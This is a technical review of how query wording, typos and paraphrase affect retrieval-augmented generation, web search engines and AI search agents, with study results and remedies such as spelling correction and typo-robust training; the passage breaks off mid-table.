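In an invented example, h falls from 0.80 to 0.60 and a is 0.85. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly without the passage loses 5 points of accuracy, while one that answers 25% loses 12. Developers mostly use RAG for things a model doesn't know, such as internal company documents or recent news, so m is low and the model can't make up for much of the drop in retrieval.

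The value of m can be lower than the model's accuracy with no passages, because a wrong passage can mislead the model. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) points out that an answer can agree fully with the retrieved evidence and still be false if the evidence is false.

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured this directly by replacing some of the retrieved passages at random. When the noise level rose from 10% to 30%, the rate at which the system retrieved a correct passage fell from 0.711 to 0.561. The answers' F1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, fell from 0.548 to 0.442. The relative drops were 21% and 19%, so the model compensated for very little of the loss in retrieval.

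### Testing the retriever and the model separately

The first four tests below come from *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) and are used together to find where a loss arises. A tester runs each of the four with both the original question and the variation. The fifth test comes from *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025).

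| Test | What the language model reads | What a loss shows |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever alone | nothing; the tester checks whether the right passages are in the top five | the retriever reacts to the wording |
| Closed-book | the question only | the wording affects the model's recall of facts |
| Oracle | the question and only correct passages | the wording affects how the model uses evidence |
| End to end | the question and whatever the retriever finds for it | the combined effect |
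| Fixed passages | the variation and the passages found for the original question | the model's own reaction under realistic conditions |

The oracle test is easier than real use because it contains no irrelevant passages. Using biomedical questions in their original wording, Perçin and colleagues found that the Llama model answered 71% correctly in the oracle test and 61% end to end with the BGE retriever. The fixed-passage test keeps the irrelevant passages, so it better estimates how much of the end-to-end loss would remain if the retriever were perfectly stable.

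### Casual, polite and clumsy questions

In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues varied the formality, readability, politeness and grammar of questions. For each of the first three traits, they used three prompts to have GPT-4o-mini rewrite 5,000 questions from each of four data sets, making them more casual, harder to read or more polite. They damaged the grammar either by adding random typos or by translating questions into Afrikaans and back.

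They combined Contriever and the newer ModernBERT Embed with nine language models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each language model received the top five passages. They scored the answers mainly by answer match, the percentage of responses that contain a reference answer.

Across all settings, Recall@5 fell by about 15% and answer match by 16.5%. The losses were especially large for Contriever on MS MARCO, where casual wording cut its Recall@5 by 40.41% and answer match by 33.38%. ModernBERT was the stronger retriever on that data set. Its Recall@5 started at 0.40, compared with Contriever's 0.25, and fell by only 15.55%.

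Answer match can also exaggerate the harm, since it rejects a correct answer in different words. The researchers had GPT-5-mini judge the answers of one pipeline, ModernBERT with the largest Qwen model. The figures are relative drops:

| Change | PopQA, answer match | PopQA, judge | MS MARCO, answer match | MS MARCO, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More casual | 10.7% | 11.8% | 20.7% | 4.1% |
| More polite | 7.4% | 6.8% | 16.6% | 1.8% |
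| Harder to read | 16.3% | 19.4% | 8.4% | 10.6% |
| Typos | 19.3% | 21.2% | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| Translated and back | 33.7% | 35.6% | 27.5% | 15.2% |

The two measures agree on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. On MS MARCO, most of the loss from casual and polite wording disappears when the judge scores the answers, so the 33.38% figure probably overstates how often people would get a wrong answer.

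Translation did the most damage on both data sets, but it can change names as well as grammar. In one question, it changed the ship's name from "HMS Blankney" to "HMS Blankey". People who checked a sample of the rewrites were allowed to accept up to two changed characters in a name, so misspelled names probably caused some of the damage.

The study also compared RAG with the same language models without retrieval. On PopQA, rewording lowered accuracy by an average of 22.53% with retrieval and 10.78% without it. The researchers conclude that the retriever is the main weak point, and the data fit that conclusion. Retrieval may still be the better choice for badly worded questions, because a system can lose a larger share of its accuracy yet give more correct answers.

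### Padding, vagueness and typos

Perçin and colleagues combined four retrievers with three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and ran more than 1,092 experiments on the 12 resulting pipelines. The retrievers were BGE, Contriever and two versions of BM25, one of which also searched titles. GPT-4o made the questions more formal, padded them with redundant information or made them vague. A program put typos in 10% or 25% of the words. These relative drops in Recall@5, calculated from the published scores, are for BGE and for BM25 without titles:

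| Change | BGE, Natural Questions | BM25, Natural Questions | BGE, BioASQ | BM25, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More formal | 5% | 9% | 3% | 16% |
| Padded | 15% | 34% | 8% | 45% |
| Vague | 20% | 34% | 16% | 26% |
| Typos in 10% of words | 23% | 28% | 16% | 21% |
| Typos in 25% of words | 47% | 52% | 23% | 34% |

Padding hurts BM25 most on BioASQ, the set of biomedical questions. One padded question about the date of the Cannes film festival also mentions filmmakers, actors and industry professionals, and each of those words can raise the BM25 score of an irrelevant passage. The paper describes BM25 as more robust to typos than dense retrievers, but BM25's relative drops were larger than BGE's on the two data sets in the table and only slightly smaller on HotpotQA.

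The prompt told GPT-4o to make the question unclear, so the figures for vague questions don't measure ordinary rewording. In the paper's example, "artist" replaces "rapper", which broadens the question's meaning.

On Natural Questions, the average accuracy of the answers rose and fell with the retriever's recall, but on BioASQ it did not. Padded and vague questions lowered BGE's recall only modestly but made the answers much worse, because the language model was reacting to the question itself. The oracle test showed the same weakness.

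The researchers correlated the changes question by question to see how well changes in recall and in the oracle test predicted changes in the final answer. For BGE with Llama on Natural Questions, the correlation was 0.27 to 0.40 for recall and at most 0.15 for the oracle test. On BioASQ, recall was the better predictor for typos (0.21 and 0.23, against 0.04 and 0.12 for the oracle test), but the oracle test was better for padding (0.35 against 0.05).

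On Natural Questions, the highest retriever correlation in any pipeline is 0.47, which accounts for only 22% of the variation. A tester can therefore use retriever losses to predict the average direction of the answers, but not which questions will fail. One reason is that recall can change without affecting the answer, for instance when the model can answer correctly without retrieval or would answer incorrectly with either wording.

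### When the system chooses whether to search

In adaptive RAG, the system searches only when a search seems necessary, and may search several times. Jang and colleagues tested two such methods in April 2026. DRAGIN triggers a search when the language model's word probabilities and attention suggest uncertainty. In Search-o1, the model writes its own search queries as it reasons. The researchers ran both methods with Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters, and QwQ, a reasoning model with 32 billion.

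The table gives accuracy and, after the slash, the average number of searches per question, with Contriever as the retriever. 2WikiMultiHopQA questions require several facts, and SQuAD questions need only one passage.

| Data set and system | Original | Misspelled | Human rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki, Llama with DRAGIN | 37.6% / 2.16 | 23.0% / 2.23 | 17.9% / 2.01 |
| 2Wiki, Llama with Search-o1 | 20.2% / 8.24 | 9.8% / 6.53 | 12.1% / 7.27 |
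| 2Wiki, QwQ with DRAGIN | 26.6% / 2.24 | 21.0% / 2.23 | 20.0% / 2.25 |
| 2Wiki, QwQ with Search-o1 | 59.2% / 4.93 | 45.8% / 4.40 | 43.4% / 4.96 |
| SQuAD, Llama with DRAGIN | 27.6% / 1.69 | 17.6% / 1.77 | 14.5% / 1.82 |
| SQuAD, Llama with Search-o1 | 16.4% / 1.93 | 14.8% / 1.94 | 11.0% / 1.95 |
| SQuAD, QwQ with DRAGIN | 27.2% / 2.03 | 22.4% / 2.26 | 21.5% / 2.08 |
| SQuAD, QwQ with Search-o1 | 38.2% / 1.27 | 33.6% / 1.32 | 27.5% / 1.35 |

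Accuracy fell in every row and was lowest on the human rewrites in seven of the eight. The number of searches often barely changed. For example, QwQ with Search-o1 made about five searches per question on 2Wiki for both the original questions and the human rewrites, but answered far fewer of the rewrites correctly.

These averages hide changes in the results for individual questions. For up to 55% of questions, at least one of two human rewrites reversed the decision whether to search. (If the two were independent, a single rewrite would reverse it for about 33% of questions.) On SQuAD, the figure was still about 45% with the model's temperature set to zero, which removes nearly all randomness from its output, so chance is not the main explanation.

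Chance may explain more of the changes in the number of searches. For QwQ with Search-o1 on 2Wiki, the number changed by 78% to 88% on average for every kind of machine rewrite. Turning a question into a statement hardly affected accuracy, yet it changed the number of searches as much as misspelling did. The main tests used a temperature of 0.7, so only rerunning the original questions would show how much of this change is due to the wording.

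The researchers trace the lost accuracy to searches that drift away from the subject. For example, when the model was given the human rewrite of the question about which of two films has the director born earlier, its fourth search was for the director of a "korean movie", although the film in question, *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, is Ethiopian. But the searches also drifted with the original wording, where the fourth was for the birth year of Giuliano Carnimeo, who directed neither film.

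Across questions, drift correlated strongly with fetching different documents (0.75 in absolute value), which is almost inevitable when the searches differ. Failed retrieval correlated with lost accuracy at only 0.20. Drift probably contributes to the loss, but these correlations don't establish it as the main cause.

### Did the human rewrites keep the meaning?

Jang and colleagues describe the human rewrites as faithful to the originals, mainly because the two have similar embedding vectors. But their instructions asked volunteers for a question with the same answer and added that "information loss, addition, or simplification is acceptable". A question with a missing detail is harder for any system, and probably for a person too. At least one rewrite, the one about the two films, also asks for a different kind of answer.

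The comparison is also weak because the volunteers rewrote 100 questions per data set, whereas the scores for original and misspelled questions come from 500. With 100 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. When the researchers used BM25 as the retriever and averaged three runs, QwQ with Search-o1 scored 62.2% on the original 2Wiki questions, 57.5% on the human rewrites and 49.0% on the misspelled ones. The loss from human rewriting was 4.7 points with BM25 and 15.8 with Contriever. For Llama with DRAGIN, the loss was large with both retrievers.

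Human rewriting of queries probably lowers accuracy, because the effect appears across models and data sets. Without an independent check of each rewrite, we don't know how much of the drop comes from wording alone.

### How much a better language model can repair

A capable model might make retrieval errors harmless by answering from its training, ignoring bad passages or searching again. The oracle tests in the Perçin study give this some support. Typos badly hurt the models' answers when they had no passages to use, but the models mostly recovered when given the correct passages, especially when only 10% of the words had typos. A misspelled question is still readable, and the passage supplies the correct spelling.

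This kind of recovery requires the right passage, which a typo can make the retriever miss. Larger models also gave only limited help in *Out of Style*. On PopQA, the loss from hard-to-read questions shrank from 22.4% with the smallest Qwen model to 16.3% with the largest, which has 24 times as many parameters. The loss from translated questions stayed at about 33%.

Answers can still change when the retrieved passages stay the same. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* used one language model to write five paraphrases of each question and another to judge whether the answers conveyed the same information. On average, two paraphrases shared between 27% and 52% of their retrieved documents, depending on the data set.

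| Data set | Agreement, each paraphrase with its own passages | Agreement, same passages for all |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8% | 88.5% |
| HotpotQA | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| MuSiQue | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| Natural Questions | 53.2% | 68.2% |

Using the same passages for every paraphrase removed between a quarter and a half of the disagreement. The rest came from how the Llama model responded to the wording, since the researchers had turned off random sampling. Yet average accuracy stayed fairly stable across the paraphrases, which is the best evidence against the alarming figures elsewhere. The paraphrases were fluent and had no typos or garbled names, so the retriever may have found different passages that were equally useful. Two different answers can also both be right, particularly for open-ended questions.

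*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared changes to the question with changes to the passages, using questions about recent finance, economics and policy documents. A robust model should answer correctly if it knows the answer or the passage contains it, and should otherwise say that the information is missing. GPT-4.1 did this for 64.5% of reworded questions with the correct passage, but for only 43.8% of original questions with altered passages. All nine models tested did worse with altered passages.

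This suggests that bad passages are harder for models to handle than bad wording, though the test was partly unfair. The prompt required models to answer strictly from the passages, but the scoring required a model that could answer correctly without the passage to do so even when the passage lacked the answer.

GPT-4.1 is now several generations old, and newer research agents can run many searches before they answer. *DeepStress* (2026) reports that some agents respond to irrelevant results by making their queries more specific, which could plausibly help them recover from a bad first search. *SAGE* (2026) found that stronger agents are more accurate because they target their searches better and select better evidence, not because they search more.

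The first wording of a query still matters a lot. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a test of finding papers that could inspire new research, an agent's first search used the query as written. That search supplied about two thirds of the relevant papers the agent saw, and later searches added few.

Agents also have no reliable way to recover what a question leaves out. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details such as a time period, or replaced technical terms with general ones, and gave the questions to three research agents, including one built on GPT-5.4. Unlike a rewording that keeps the meaning, these changes remove information, but people often leave such information out. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final queries from three junior researchers, the final query included information missing from the first. The agents seldom asked for the missing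 details and tended to fill the gaps with assumptions from their training. Their reports met the original need less well, but the cited sources supported the claims about as often as before, so checking the citations would not reveal the problem.

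## What this shows about deployed search engines and AI assistants

Someone who types "average home coast" into Google will probably see results for "average home cost", because Google corrects the query before searching. Laboratory tests usually send the misspelled query straight to the retriever, so their results can't be used to estimate how often a large search engine returns poor results to its users.

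### Safeguards that laboratory tests omit

In a 2021 post, Google described how its spelling correction works. When the system is very confident it has found an error, it shows results for the corrected query and links back to the original. When it is less sure, it asks "did you mean" and lets the user choose. An older version replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard until it reached a popular word. The newer one is a neural network with more than 680 million parameters that uses the rest of the query as context and runs in under two milliseconds. A list of known errors would not be enough, because many misspellings occur only once. The post doesn't give the share of errors the system corrects.

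Search engines also suggest or substitute another query when the original finds little. *On automatic testing of web search engines* (Xiang, 2015) summarises a study by Altingovde and colleagues of queries for which Bing, Google and Yahoo! returned few or no results. One engine, which the study does not name, automatically showed results for its own suggested query in about 62% of these cases. The other two offered a suggestion in most of them.

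Click data can help when a query shares no words with the right page. If many people who type an odd phrase click the same page, an engine can learn to return that page for the phrase. Google also learns from whether people accept its spelling suggestions. A standard test collection has no such history. Commercial systems can also run several retrievers side by side, so that one finds a page another has missed. By contrast, Penha and colleagues used only BM25 as the first stage, and Li and colleagues tested each dense retriever by itself.

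A simple calculation shows how much correction could matter:

average loss = share of queries with errors × share left uncorrected × loss on each uncorrected query

Suppose that 10% of queries contain an error, the engine corrects 80% of those errors, and each uncorrected error lowers the query's score by an average of 40%. The average loss over all queries is 0.8%, compared with 4% without any correction, but the queries with uncorrected errors still lose 40%. These queries probably include a disproportionate share of misspelled rare names, which are hard to correct and lower scores the most.

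The laboratory tests mainly compare retrievers, so the missing safeguards don't invalidate them. A company that puts an openly available retriever behind its own search box may have no spelling correction and too few users to learn from clicks. The laboratory losses are a more realistic guide for that company.

### How many queries contain errors

Google said in both 2020 and 2021 that one in ten of its daily queries is misspelled. This is the best available figure because it comes from an engine's own traffic, but Google can count only the errors it recognises. Hagen and colleagues give a figure of 26%, which comes from conference slides that name no source for it. In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) ran an ordinary spellchecker over the queries in three public data sets and found errors in about 16%. This figure is only approximate because spellcheckers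 tend to flag unfamiliar names and miss errors that happen to be real words, such as "coast" for "cost".

The same slides also give no source for their estimate that 70% of information-seeking queries are bare keywords, but query length gives it some support. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier log study in which queries were typically two to four words long, too short for most full questions. The MS MARCO queries used in many laboratory tests average about six words. One uncorrected typo therefore damages a larger part of a typical web query than of a typical test query, which partly offsets the benefit of the safeguards.

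### Rewording queries to commercial engines

Outsiders can't inspect a commercial engine's index, and nobody can grade every page on the web. Metamorphic testing gets around this by checking whether the results for two related queries compare as they should, so the tester doesn't need to know the right results for either query. For example, "Seoul traffic" and "traffic Seoul" should return mostly the same pages.

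*Automated functional testing of online search services* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) used the method on Google, Yahoo! and Microsoft's Live Search, and found that the engines could miss pages in their own indexes and rank pages in logically inconsistent ways. *Metamorphic testing for software quality assessment* (Zhou, Xiang and Chen, 2016) applied it to Google, Bing, the Chinese edition of Bing, and Baidu. Xiang's thesis reports testing the same four engines with more than 50 million queries over nine months.

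In one test, Xiang combined 20 city names, seven words for days or times of day, and 20 everyday topics into 680 two-word queries. A program sent each query in both word orders every hour for 548 hours and compared the top 50 results. Google's average Jaccard overlap was 0.91, or about 48 shared pages out of 50. The other three engines scored between 0.52 and 0.54, or about 34 or 35 shared pages. BM25 would have scored 1 because it ignores word order. The test doesn't show whether the changed pages were near the top of the list, where most people look, or whether they were worse than the ones they replaced.

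Some of the change had causes other than wording. On 13 January 2014, Bing returned 25 results for "Seoul traffic" and none for "traffic Seoul". Six weeks later it returned about three million for each, with 36 of the top 50 in common. A temporary fault probably caused the empty page in January. Xiang's overlap scores compare the two word orders but do not subtract how much the results change when the same query is repeated, so they may overstate the effect of the swap.

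A second test gives clearer evidence of errors. It used names of people, companies and drugs, each in quotation marks, in combinations that returned at most 20 pages. A page that contains all the names should appear when they are entered in any order, and with so few results, ranking can't explain its absence. In one case Baidu returned two pages for one order and 28 for the reverse. Google was again the most consistent of the four search engines.

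Xiang also repeated the word swap within single internet domains. All four engines were least consistent in ".com" and most consistent in ".lc", the small domain of Saint Lucia. This fits the idea that rankings are less stable when many pages have similar scores. Bing's result has a simpler explanation, though, because it found only about 40 pages per query in ".lc", so nearly all of them fitted into the top 50 in any order.

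These results are more than ten years old and are weak evidence of how the same engines behave today. By October 2020, Google was using BERT for almost every English query. In a more recent audit, *Generative Engine Optimization*, Chen and Chen (2025) sent 100 shopping queries to Google, Gemini, ChatGPT and Perplexity, each in a basic version and seven variants. They report that AI search services differ in their sensitivity to phrasing. Some variants add an instruction, such as to justify each choice or name sources, so they change the request as well as its wording.

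Audits of AI assistants are also difficult because the tester usually sees only the pages an assistant cites. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating citations as a complete record of what the system retrieved. In the logs that Amani and colleagues collected, ChatGPT cited 13% of the pages its searches returned and Grok cited 2%. Two answers could therefore cite different pages even if their searches returned the same ones. Results for one service also may not apply to another from the same company, since a 2026 audit by Grossman and colleagues found little overlap between the sources of Google Search, Google's AI Overviews and Gemini.

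### Which brands an assistant recommends

The most direct test of rewording on current AI assistants is *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026). The study tested product and service recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, at low and high reasoning effort, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with each company's own web search switched on.

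The researchers started with about 20 prompts, such as a request for the best CRM (software for managing customer relationships), and wrote about five variants of each. Cosmetic variants replaced a word, as in "top CRM" for "best CRM", or changed the form of the request, as in "recommend a CRM". Other variants added a constraint, such as a country or a company size. The researchers ran every variant 20 times on each of three model settings, for about 6,000 runs. They used another 6,000 runs to repeat 50 separate prompts unchanged and measure how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same.

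Two other language models then checked each answer, and a brand counted as recommended only if both classified it that way. The last column of the table gives each overlap as the number of brands two lists of ten would share.

| Comparison | Jaccard overlap of brands | Shared brands in two lists of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, same model | 0.50–0.61 | about 7 |
| Same prompt, the other company's model | 0.33 | 5 |
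| Cosmetic rewording | 0.288 | 4 or 5 |
| Country, language or more detail added | 0.135 | 2 or 3 |

The 95% confidence interval for cosmetic rewordings runs from 0.215 to 0.361, well below the lowest rerun figure. Jack and colleagues go beyond their results when they conclude that the prompt's wording, rather than what the buyer wants, mostly determines which brands appear.

The overlap of 0.135 is weak evidence of fragility, because a more specific request should get a different answer. The best CRM for a start-up with fewer than 50 employees may not suit a bank, and a buyer in Germany may need different software from a buyer in Britain. Penha and colleagues excluded such changes from their tests because they alter the query's meaning.

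The cosmetic figure is more relevant, but some of those variants also differ in meaning. "Compare top CRM tools" calls for several products, while "which CRM should I use" can be answered with one. Jaccard overlap is low whenever one list is much longer than the other. If one answer recommends three brands and another the same three plus five more, the overlap is 0.375, although the answers don't conflict.

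Another problem is that the baseline comes from different prompts. Some markets have a few dominant brands and others have dozens of similar ones, so the answers to some prompts vary more than others even without rewording. If the 20 reworded prompts were about crowded markets, identical reruns of them might overlap by only 0.40, which would cut the gap from at least 0.21 to about 0.11. Jack and colleagues ran every variant 20 times, so they could calculate a baseline for the same prompts from their own data.

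Even with the published baseline, rewording a prompt accounts for less of the change than simply rerunning it. The three settings used for the reworded prompts had an average rerun overlap of 0.55, so the lists changed by 0.45 with identical wording and by 0.71 with cosmetic rewording. The difference of 0.26, a little over a third of the total change, is a rough estimate of the effect of rewording.

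The effect on buyers is also unclear. As Jack and colleagues acknowledge, a request for the best CRM has many plausible answers, so two lists with few brands in common may be equally useful. The difference between lists matters more to sellers, since a small change in phrasing may determine whether a customer hears of them.

All four researchers work for Unusual, a company that sells advice on how brands appear in AI answers. They argue against a common product in that market, which tracks how often assistants mention a brand in response to a fixed set of prompts. Their commercial interest is a reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. They also took their measurements within single days, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since. Higher reasoning effort did not appear to help, changing the overlap between rewordings by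 at most 0.05, but only the OpenAI model answered the reworded prompts at both effort levels.

Cosmetic rewording probably changes an assistant's recommendations more than chance alone would, since the gap is large and appears with models from two companies. The size of the gap will remain uncertain until someone repeats the test with matched prompts and lists of equal length.

### When an agent writes the query

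An assistant with web search normally writes its own queries, so the user's words may never reach the index. Amani and colleagues studied chat histories donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' messages had more than 20 words, while almost all the search queries had fewer than 15. The average number of queries per message ranged from 1.8 for Claude to 4.6 for Grok. Claude sent them one at a time, while the others often sent several at once. Later queries tended to include more exact dates, places and names.

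Pezzuti and colleagues compared the queries of two open-source agents with the questions the agents had to answer. About 5% of the agents' queries contained spelling errors, compared with 16% of the original questions. Words such as "what" and "how" were 25% to 50% less common in the agents' queries. On HotpotQA, whose questions average 15.7 words, the largest agent's queries averaged about 8.4 words, but on MS MARCO the length hardly changed. The agents usually added or removed words early in a search and later repeated earlier queries. One agent made 186 searches for a single question. These agents used small models with three or seven billion parameters, so stronger agents may get stuck less often.

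*Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analyses 14.44 million search requests that agents sent to a research service between June and December 2025. The service searches fixed copies of the web with a dense retriever, so the researchers could rerun the queries and compare the results. They had a language model classify a sample of the changes from one query to the next.

| Change from one query to the next | Share of changes | Jaccard overlap of results |
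|---|---|---|
| Another side of the same topic | 37% | 0.07 |
| Identical or nearly identical query | 32% | 0.78 |
| Narrower query | 22% | 0.23 |
| Broader query | 9% | 0.23 |

In one session, an agent narrowed a search on Napoleon's campaigns to Italy in 1796, dropped that detail, and then turned to the expedition to Egypt. Such changes should bring new results. Near-duplicates are closer to the query variations in laboratory tests. Their overlap of 0.78 means two lists of ten results would share about nine documents. But this category includes exact repeats, which should return the same documents each time. If 30% of the pairs were exact repeats, for example, the overlap for the reworded pairs would be about 0.69.

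Near-duplicate queries became more common as searches went on. In fact-finding sessions, they made up 43% of the query changes by the ninth step. An agent that keeps making small edits to a failed query will mostly see the same documents again. The logs don't show whether the agents found what they needed, so some of these repeats may have been deliberate checks.

People show which results were useful by clicking on them, but Ning and colleagues point out that AI agents read results through a program and leave no such signal. A search engine that mostly serves agents would therefore have less evidence for learning that two wordings mean the same thing.

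### Which kinds of variation still matter

Ordinary typing errors should matter less when an agent writes the query, because a language model can usually tell what the user meant. Names are the likely exception. If someone misspells an unfamiliar surname, the agent may replace it with the correctly spelled name of another person. A search engine that does this shows the user the correction and offers a search for the original spelling, but an assistant may answer without mentioning the change.

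Grammar and word order should also matter less, since the agent writes its own short query from a long message. But this creates more keyword-style queries, which the newer embedding models in the Hagen study handled worst on one of its two test sets. Developers of a retriever for agents should therefore test it with short, correctly spelled queries that contain few question words, since a test set full of typos would poorly match the queries agents send.

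The user's wording can still affect the search. In the donated chats, about 30% of the terms in an agent's first query appeared in the user's latest message, so an unusual synonym or a misleading technical term can end up in the query. Missing details are a greater risk, since the research agents in the Wen study seldom asked for them.

The rest of the conversation influences the search even more than the latest message does. About 80% of the terms in the first query could be traced to the rest of the conversation, so the same question can lead to different searches after different conversations. Many people ask follow-up questions, but a test that sends each question to a fresh chat doesn't measure this effect.

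Wording can also affect whether the assistant searches. In the laboratory tests by Jang and colleagues, rewording often reversed the decision to search. If commercial assistants behave similarly, a user could get an answer from current web pages with one phrasing and from the model's memory with another. Commercial assistants also differ in how often they search. In a comparison that did not test rewording, the same 1,000 messages were sent to two models through the companies' programming interfaces. GPT-5.3-chat searched in response to 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in response to 825.

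Early searches can influence later ones too. In the Ning study, 54% of the new words in an agent's queries had appeared in documents the service had already returned. This is consistent with a poor first query affecting later ones, though it doesn't prove that the agents took the words from those documents. Sending several different queries at once could reduce the risk, because one query may find a page that another misses.

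### Who bears the cost

None of these audits compares the results that different groups of people get, so there is no direct measure of who is affected most. Google's figure of one in ten queries being misspelled is an average, and errors may be concentrated among a few users. If 5% of people misspelled half their queries and everyone else misspelled 8%, the overall rate would still be about 10%. Google distinguishes typing slips from errors by people who don't know how to spell a word. People who don't know the spelling may find it harder to judge whether a "did you mean" suggestion is right.

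The closest evidence on second-language writers is the laboratory test in *Out of Style* that translated questions into Afrikaans and back. It is only a rough guide, because machine translation makes different mistakes than people do.

The language of a query also changes which sources a person sees. Chen and Chen translated 100 English shopping queries into Chinese, Japanese, German, French and Spanish and compared the websites that each service returned or cited. The average Jaccard overlap with the English results was mostly below 0.1 for Google and close to zero for OpenAI's search model. Claude used many more of the same sites in every language. Low overlap may be useful, because a shopper in Japan probably wants Japanese shops and reviews. To find out whether second-language writers get worse results, researchers would need to collect queries from them, have fluent speakers correct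 the wording without changing the request, and compare the results for both versions.

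## Making a pipeline less sensitive to wording

Developers can change the query before the search, train the retriever on more varied queries, or combine the results of several searches. Changing the query does not require rebuilding the index, but a retrained retriever usually has to encode the whole collection again.

Each of these remedies can also harm queries that already worked. If a share m of queries is misspelled, the overall effect of a remedy for misspellings is

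net change = m × gain on misspelled queries − (1 − m) × loss on correct queries

Google reports that 10% of its queries are misspelled. At that rate, losing one point on correctly spelled queries cancels a nine-point gain on misspelled ones.

### Spelling correction

In 2022, Zhuang and Zuccon put two spelling correctors in front of a BERT-based dense retriever. Pyspellchecker is a free, rule-based program, while Microsoft's Bing spelling service uses neural networks and data on how people use the search engine. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks on MS MARCO, and the last column applies the formula's weights with m at 10%.

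| Corrector | Correct queries | Queries with a typo | Average if 10% have a typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.325 | 0.136 | 0.306 |
| pyspellchecker | 0.276 | 0.231 | 0.272 |
| Microsoft | 0.324 | 0.303 | 0.322 |

The Microsoft corrector recovered 88% of the loss from typos and did almost no harm. It may have had an advantage, because the MS MARCO queries come from the logs of Microsoft's own search engine, Bing. But it did even better on 60 real misspelled queries from an old AOL log, where it raised nDCG@10 from 0.283 to 0.716. Correcting the same queries by hand raised it to 0.722.

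The free spelling corrector recovered half of the loss but also changed words that were already right, which lowered the score on correct queries by 15%. It would raise the average score only if more than about a third of queries contained typos. A developer who tested it only on misspelled queries would see a large gain, miss the harm to correct queries, and could end up making the search engine worse overall.

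Spelling correctors are most likely to damage rare names. A corrector that relies on a list of known words may replace "theraderm" with a more common word if the list doesn't include it, which removes the most important word in the query. To reduce this risk, the corrector can leave a word unchanged if it occurs several times in the collection. A single occurrence is weak evidence because documents contain typos too. When a correction is uncertain, the system can search for both spellings. If the names come from a known list, such as a product catalogue, the system can look for the intended name by comparing letter sequences in the query with those in the list.

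A corrector that looks only for unknown words also misses errors that are real words. Keyboard slips rarely produce these, but speech recognition often does, according to *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval* (2022). A voice search service therefore needs a corrector that considers the whole query and a test set made from speech.

### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can correct spelling, complete a vague follow-up question and turn keywords into a sentence in one step, and the gains can be large. In Penha and colleagues' experiments, back-translation happened to turn "what is sosiology" into "what is sociology", which raised a BERT re-ranker's nDCG@10 by 0.47. In the conversational search study, having T5 rewrite follow-up questions more than doubled nDCG@3.

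Rewriting queries is especially useful when the index is hard to rebuild. Mekonnen and colleagues sent non-English queries to PAG, the generative retriever that plans ahead, while keeping its index in English. Translating the queries recovered substantially more of the lost performance than training the model to plan for a foreign query as it would for the English one.

The main risk is that rewriting changes the query's meaning. About a quarter of GPT-4's paraphrases failed the human check in the Alaofi study, so paraphrasing every query would needlessly damage many that already worked. Prompting the model only to correct spelling and add missing context should be safer, though it could still miscorrect unfamiliar names. Rewriting also adds a model call to every search, and the model may rewrite the same query differently the next time.

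### Training on typos

A company can train the retriever itself to tolerate typos. In Zhuang and Zuccon's 2021 method, a program puts typos in some of the training queries but leaves the relevant passages the same, so the model learns to find the right passage from either spelling. The method works for BERT re-rankers as well as dense retrievers.

Their 2022 method, self-teaching, uses the correct query to teach the model how to treat the misspelled one. For each query, the model scores a set of passages, and a softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

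P(pᵢ | q) = exp(s(q, pᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(q, pⱼ))

Here s(q, pᵢ) is the inner product of the query's vector and the passage's vector. If q is the correct query, q′ the misspelled one and p⁺ the relevant passage, training minimises

loss = −log P(p⁺ | q) + Σᵢ P(pᵢ | q′) × log(P(pᵢ | q′) / P(pᵢ | q))

The first term is small when the correctly spelled query gives the relevant passage a large share. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when both spellings give the same shares and grows as the shares diverge. In this invented example with three passages, the typo puts Melbourne ahead of Sydney.

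| Passage | Score, "sydney climate" | Share | Score, "sydeny climate" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney's climate (relevant) | 3 | 0.665 | 2 | 0.245 |
| Melbourne's climate | 2 | 0.245 | 3 | 0.665 |
| House prices in Sydney | 1 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.090 |

With natural logarithms, the first term is −log 0.665 = 0.41. The second is

0.245 × log(0.245 / 0.665) + 0.665 × log(0.665 / 0.245) + 0.090 × log(0.090 / 0.090) = −0.245 + 0.665 + 0 = 0.42

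The total loss is 0.83. If training changes the scores for the misspelled query to 2.5, 2.5 and 1, the second term falls to 0.11. It reaches zero when the scores are 3, 2 and 1, or 2, 1 and 0, because the shares depend only on the differences between scores. This suits retrieval because the ranking also depends only on those differences.

The model could also shrink the second term by scoring the correct query worse. To prevent this, the training program treats the correct query's shares as fixed when adjusting the model to reduce that term. Zhuang and Zuccon found that this made training more stable and slightly improved the results.

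They tried both methods with BERT and with the letter-based CharacterBERT. The MS MARCO columns show mean reciprocal rank on queries with artificial typos, and the AOL columns show nDCG@10 on the 60 real queries.

| Model and training | MS MARCO, correct | MS MARCO, typo | AOL, corrected | AOL, as typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
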